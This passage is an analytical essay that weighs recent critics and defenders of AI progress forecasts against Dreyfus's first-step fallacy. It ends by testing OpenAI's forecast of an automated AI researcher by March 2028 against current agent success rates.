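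Several of today's critics say that the reasoning behind these forecasts is weak and that the forecasts will fail. The second claim is harder to show.

### Melanie Mitchell in 2021 and 2026

Melanie Mitchell, who worked on Copycat with Douglas Hofstadter, described four fallacies about AI in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021). The first was the continuum assumption, which she illustrated with claims that the chess machine Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 were steps toward much broader AI. Like Dreyfus, she thought common sense had always been the unexpected obstacle.

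Her point holds up well for Deep Blue, whose chess hardware contributed little to later AI, but less well for GPT-3. OpenAI trained larger networks on more text, added reinforcement learning, and got models that write software and prove theorems. GPT-3 was a step toward those abilities, though nobody could be sure of that when it came out in 2020.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, Mitchell's main criticism is that today's models are "jagged," meaning that they do very well on some problems and fail on others that a person would find similar. We can therefore learn less about a model from its test performance than we can about a person from theirs. She now puts less emphasis on whether narrow programs can lead to general ones.

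One of her examples is GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The earlier problems, or ones very like them, were probably in its training data. This is a good reason to distrust some benchmark scores, but it can't explain a proof of a theorem nobody had proved before.

Mitchell also compares recent forecasts with older ones that failed. In 1965 Simon expected machines to do any work a person can do within 20 years. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because networks would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, there is a shortage of radiologists. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do. That period is nearly over, and the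 success rates OpenAI reported for its agents in October are far too low to show that models can do all of that work.

Mitchell argues that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks. For example, a radiologist who reads scans also has to decide which details matter for a particular patient and talk to other doctors. Her criticism therefore applies more strongly to forecasts about jobs than to forecasts about what a model can do on a specified task.

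### The fallacy under its own name

*The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson by Bergstrom and West in an online course about language models, applies Dreyfus's term to forecasts about these models. The lesson defines the fallacy as the idea that surprisingly fast recent progress makes even greater progress inevitable. This definition is broader than Dreyfus's because it covers a long run of successes as well as a first one.

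Their first example of the fallacy is the claim that language models can't do math yet but will only get better, a claim that turned out to be right.

Bergstrom and West also gave reasons to expect a slowdown. Developers would run out of text written by people, and models trained on the output of other models would get worse. Training on model output can have this effect when nobody filters out the bad output. In mathematics, though, a proof checker can reject wrong answers before the next round of training. The objection to training on model output is stronger for essays or legal advice, where no such checker exists.

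Critics who cite the first-step fallacy are right that progress isn't inevitable, but a forecaster who gives something a 60% chance of happening by 2030 hasn't claimed that it is inevitable. To criticize that forecast, the critics would have to argue that the limits they describe will probably stop progress before then.

### LeCun's argument from a child's eyes

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong kind of neural network. Brown University (2026) reports that he called the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS." His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, which predict the results of an action and can use those predictions to plan.

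LeCun supports his view with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported in November:

- A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerve carries two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes.

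A small child has seen about as much data as nearly all the text on the public internet contains. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation shows that text leaves out a great deal, but not that the missing data is necessary. Most of what a child sees changes little from one second to the next, so a byte of video usually contains much less new information than a byte of text. People born blind also learn to speak and reason without any of that visual data. And developers now also train the leading models on images and with reinforcement learning.

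LeCun's better evidence is about what machines still can't do. According to Fortune (2026), he said at Davos in January that language models had succeeded "because language is easy," and pointed to the lack of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars. In October he said that current AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those exceptions matter a lot for forecasts of AI research, which consists mostly of mathematics and software.

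### Marcus and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes an argument closer to Dreyfus's. When OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October, he wrote that the system behind them "could be a legitimate step toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, "with no generality whatsoever." Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which, because OpenAI had not described the method or said how often it failed. McCarthy had made much the same complaint about AI papers in the 1970s.

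After Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, listed what people had contributed. He credited Alpöge with months of guidance. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that many people had spent years writing. Few other fields have a comparable library. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, an amazing result that didn't generalize to much else.

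Marcus is right to ask about supplied structure, but the comparison with Deep Blue is poor. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions about contracts. Claude may not have improved at answering questions about contracts when it improved at mathematics, though, and that part of Marcus's argument still needs an answer.

Marcus has also changed his assessment as models improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps compact symbolic notes on how each unfamiliar puzzle works, such as which control moves which part. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had argued for years that AI needed symbolic models of the world. Evans had to choose the relations that ANALOGY used, but Astra works out its own. Marcus said the key question was how robust this ability is.

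Critics can also make Bar-Hillel's mistake of treating a present failure as permanent. An article in Communications of the ACM discussed how models such as OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Because Simon had solved it with AI in 1957, the article concluded that the chances of such models reaching AGI seemed "truly remote."

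With *n* discs, the puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight discs. A model that gets 99% of its moves right and never corrects a mistake would finish about 8% of the time. At 99.9%, it would finish about 77% of the time. Because a small gain in accuracy can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, failing the puzzle is weak evidence of a permanent limit. The article noted that many people also get the eight-disc version wrong.

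### Capability and dependable use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much more of the optimists' case. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they called AI "normal" by comparing it to electricity and the internet. They did not mean that its effects would be small. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but they expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects more than progress in capabilities does.

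This adds a step after Bar-Hillel's second one. Once a system is good at a task, people still have to be able to rely on it and reorganize their work around it.

There is some evidence that reliability doesn't improve in step with capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of new models, even as capabilities rose. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and barely at all on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants.

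The gap is easier to understand with two ways of scoring repeated attempts. One counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and the other only if all of them do. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of five independent attempts:

- The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%.
- The chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

A mathematician who can check every proof benefits from the first figure, but an airline that uses an agent to change passengers' bookings has to worry about the second. The study came out in February, before the models that produced this year's biggest results, so its figures may already be too low.

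In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) considers the normal-technology view correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He still thinks no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Kapoor therefore have a good case against forecasts that jump from a new capability to immediate economic change, but a much weaker case against forecasts that the capability will arrive.

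### The case that today's systems are different

Unlike the five early programs, a language model can attempt almost any task people can put into words. It often does badly at first, but later versions improve on many tasks at once. On this view, forecasters no longer have to assume that narrow skill will become general, because the systems were general from the start.

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made an early version of this argument in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They tested GPT-4 on mathematics, law, medicine and programming, and thought people could reasonably see it as an early, incomplete AGI. In one test, they asked it for code that would draw a unicorn. They then removed the horn from an altered version of the code and asked the model to put it back, and the model added it in the right place. This was a small test of the kind Charniak had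 imagined for STUDENT, since the model had to work out what the changed code would draw.

Bubeck and colleagues also reported basic mistakes. GPT-4 gave 88 for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, but got the correct answer of 92 when asked to show its steps. They thought that further progress might need something beyond predicting the next word. AI companies have since kept the networks but added reinforcement learning to their training, so the claim that one method took models from chat to research mathematics is only partly true.

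By February 2026, a commentary in *Nature* had argued that AGI had already arrived. It judged language models by the standard we use for people, who don't have to be perfect to count as intelligent, and found the models broad and deep enough to meet it. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that this argument depends on functionalism, roughly the view that a machine that behaves as if it thinks does think. The dispute has limited bearing on forecasts, because today's models, whatever we call them, can't yet do all the work that OpenAI expects of an automated researcher.

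Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wrote in a post that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test," including making better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He added that earlier results might have come from problems that happened to be easy for AI, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign.

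This is a good answer to one criticism of the early programs, that their designers picked tasks that suited their methods. Forecasters had also expected the proof around 2035, so its early arrival should change their estimates more than an expected success would.

Yudkowsky compared the result to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, well short of the 90% used in weapons. Nearly nine tenths of the work of reaching 90% is done by the time uranium reaches 15%. His comparison therefore assumes that the hardest part comes first, the opposite of what Bar-Hillel believed. Physicists understand why this is true of uranium, but nobody has comparable knowledge about AI.

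Marcus and Yudkowsky both expect the methods to work best where a machine can check the results. They disagree about how much important work can be checked this way, and about whether success there will extend to other work.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more concerned about critics who never say what would change their minds. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he recalls that 20 years ago even his skeptical colleagues would have treated AI solving a famous mathematical problem as a reason to panic. He now objects to a "shell game" in which people dismiss each result once AI achieves it and ask for another. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), he writes that someone at a dinner in November asked him whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He advised against being sure, and he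 says he learned of the proof the next morning.

His complaint is fair, though an impressive result can still be weak evidence of ability at a different task. Critics can avoid the problem by naming their tests in advance, as Marcus did for a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on ten tasks. As of September, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them.

### Dreyfus on neural networks

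Dreyfus's comments on neural networks are a useful test of the fallacy because we now know much more about how neural networks developed. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to develop into a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence." In 1972 Dreyfus called the enthusiasm for perceptrons a "perfect illustration" of the first-step fallacy, but he granted that a sufficiently complex network might be able to learn.

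He had good reason to be unimpressed. The simplest kind of perceptron can't even learn to respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. It multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and responds if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. The task puts these conditions on the weights:

1. It must respond to either input alone, so *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*.
2. It must not respond when both are off, so *t* is at least 0.
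3. It must not respond when both are on, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is at most *t*.

By the first condition, *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, the sum is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the third condition. No weights would work, so more training can't help.

Adding another layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third turns on when the first unit is on and the second is off. Researchers still needed a good way to train the middle layers, and then far more data and computing power.

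Dreyfus was therefore right that success on simple patterns was poor evidence for a machine that could talk and write. But neural networks did eventually produce such machines, about 65 years after the *Times* report. The enthusiasts had badly underestimated how much work remained, as Bar-Hillel would have expected, but their approach was useful. It would have been wrong to read "perfect illustration" as a prediction that networks would never produce such a machine.

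By 1992 Dreyfus welcomed neural networks as an alternative to symbolic AI but doubted that they would generalize as people do. To treat a new case like an old one, a network has to pick out the right similarity, and any two things are similar in countless ways. He suggested that to find the same similarities important as people do, a network might require a humanlike body and human needs.

Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review gives a good example of what worried him. Researchers trained a network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, and it was very accurate. But photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler, and the network had partly learned to detect rulers.

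This doubt has held up less well than Dreyfus's criticism of perceptrons, though he wasn't entirely wrong. Language models have no body, yet they usually identify which similarity matters in an unfamiliar question, and they can solve puzzles with new rules. Dreyfus gave little reason to expect either from a disembodied network. Still, Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and has reason to be optimistic about networks, said in the fall of 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." These systems learn differently from people, which has so far made their abilities uneven but hasn't kept them from becoming useful.

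### One forecast examined: an automated AI researcher by March 2028

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the forecast on a livestream in the fall of 2025. According to The Information, he said the company expected AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reports that the 2028 system would be able to set its own research questions.

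OpenAI has said that it is making strong progress toward the second goal, but its September report doesn't explain why it chose that date. Set out like the inference from the early programs, the reasoning would be:

1. AI agents can now do the work of a research intern.
2. In people, this work requires many of the abilities of a full researcher.
3. An intern and a researcher differ only in degree.
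4. So another 18 months of similar progress will produce an automated researcher.

The first premise is true under OpenAI's definition, which is generous. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The word "intern" also makes the second and third premises sound more natural than they are, since human interns often do become researchers. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, whom Mitchell quotes, warned in 1976 about giving programs names like "UNDERSTAND." He suggested calling them something like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed the claims made about them. The forecast that the system will be a researcher in 18 months more obviously needs an argument when the system is called "G0034" instead of an "intern."

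**The size objection** is aimed at the fourth premise. Pachocki allowed less than a year for the first goal and 18 months for the second, so he already expected the second step to be larger. Bar-Hillel would ask why it should be less than twice as large, when the second step on most of the early tasks took more than ten times as long as the first. But the comparison depends on when we start counting. The first step took six years if we count from GPT-3 rather than the livestream.

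OpenAI's own success rates give a better idea of the distance. Between March and October, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, so the odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of about 2.9 in seven months. If the odds keep growing at that rate for another 17 months, they will reach about 10.8 by March 2028, a success rate of 92%.

That would be a large improvement, but agents would still fail at one in twelve tasks that take a person half a day or less, and research projects often last for months. The calculation is uncertain because it uses only two measurements and AI could speed up its own development. But on the current trend, the date looks too early for a system that works for months with little help.

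Results on longer projects could answer the size objection. OpenAI could set aside a fixed collection of real projects that took its staff a month or more, and publish how often new agents finish them without help. If the success rate rose from 5% to 50% within a year, the second step would be much smaller than we would expect from Bar-Hillel's argument.

**The direction objection** puts the second and third premises in doubt. A researcher has to decide which questions are worth asking and which results to believe, and an agent might get much better at assigned tasks without learning to make either judgment. Wang's program for finding theorems, for example, had almost no way to pick out the interesting ones.

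OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. By August, agents were doing more in every phase than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the text they produced. That small fraction is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, and researchers may prefer to make the decisions themselves.

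Decisions could still limit how much agents speed up research. Suppose they take 20% of a researcher's time, and agents do the other 80% of the work a hundred times as fast. The whole job then takes 0.2 + 0.8/100, or 0.208, of the original time, which makes research about 4.8 times as fast. Even if agents did their share instantly, research would be only five times as fast.

Yudkowsky's argument is a partial answer. AI researchers can often test whether a choice was good by checking whether the new model scores better. Developers could in principle train agents on the outcomes of the agents' own choices, as Samuel's program learned from its games. But each test may take weeks of expensive computing, and some research has no clear score. It is much harder to measure whether a model is safe than whether it writes better code.

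A test of the direction objection, that agents are only good at assigned work, would have to let the agents choose the questions. OpenAI could give a group of agents and a group of its researchers the same computing budget for six months, with nobody steering the agents. The company would publish the scoring rules before the work began, and outside experts would judge the results without knowing which group produced them. If the agents matched the researchers, the objection would be hard to maintain.

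OpenAI's agents might also pass the first test by finishing month-long projects without help, but fail the second by choosing poor projects. Such agents would still change how people do research, but they would not yet be the researcher OpenAI forecast.
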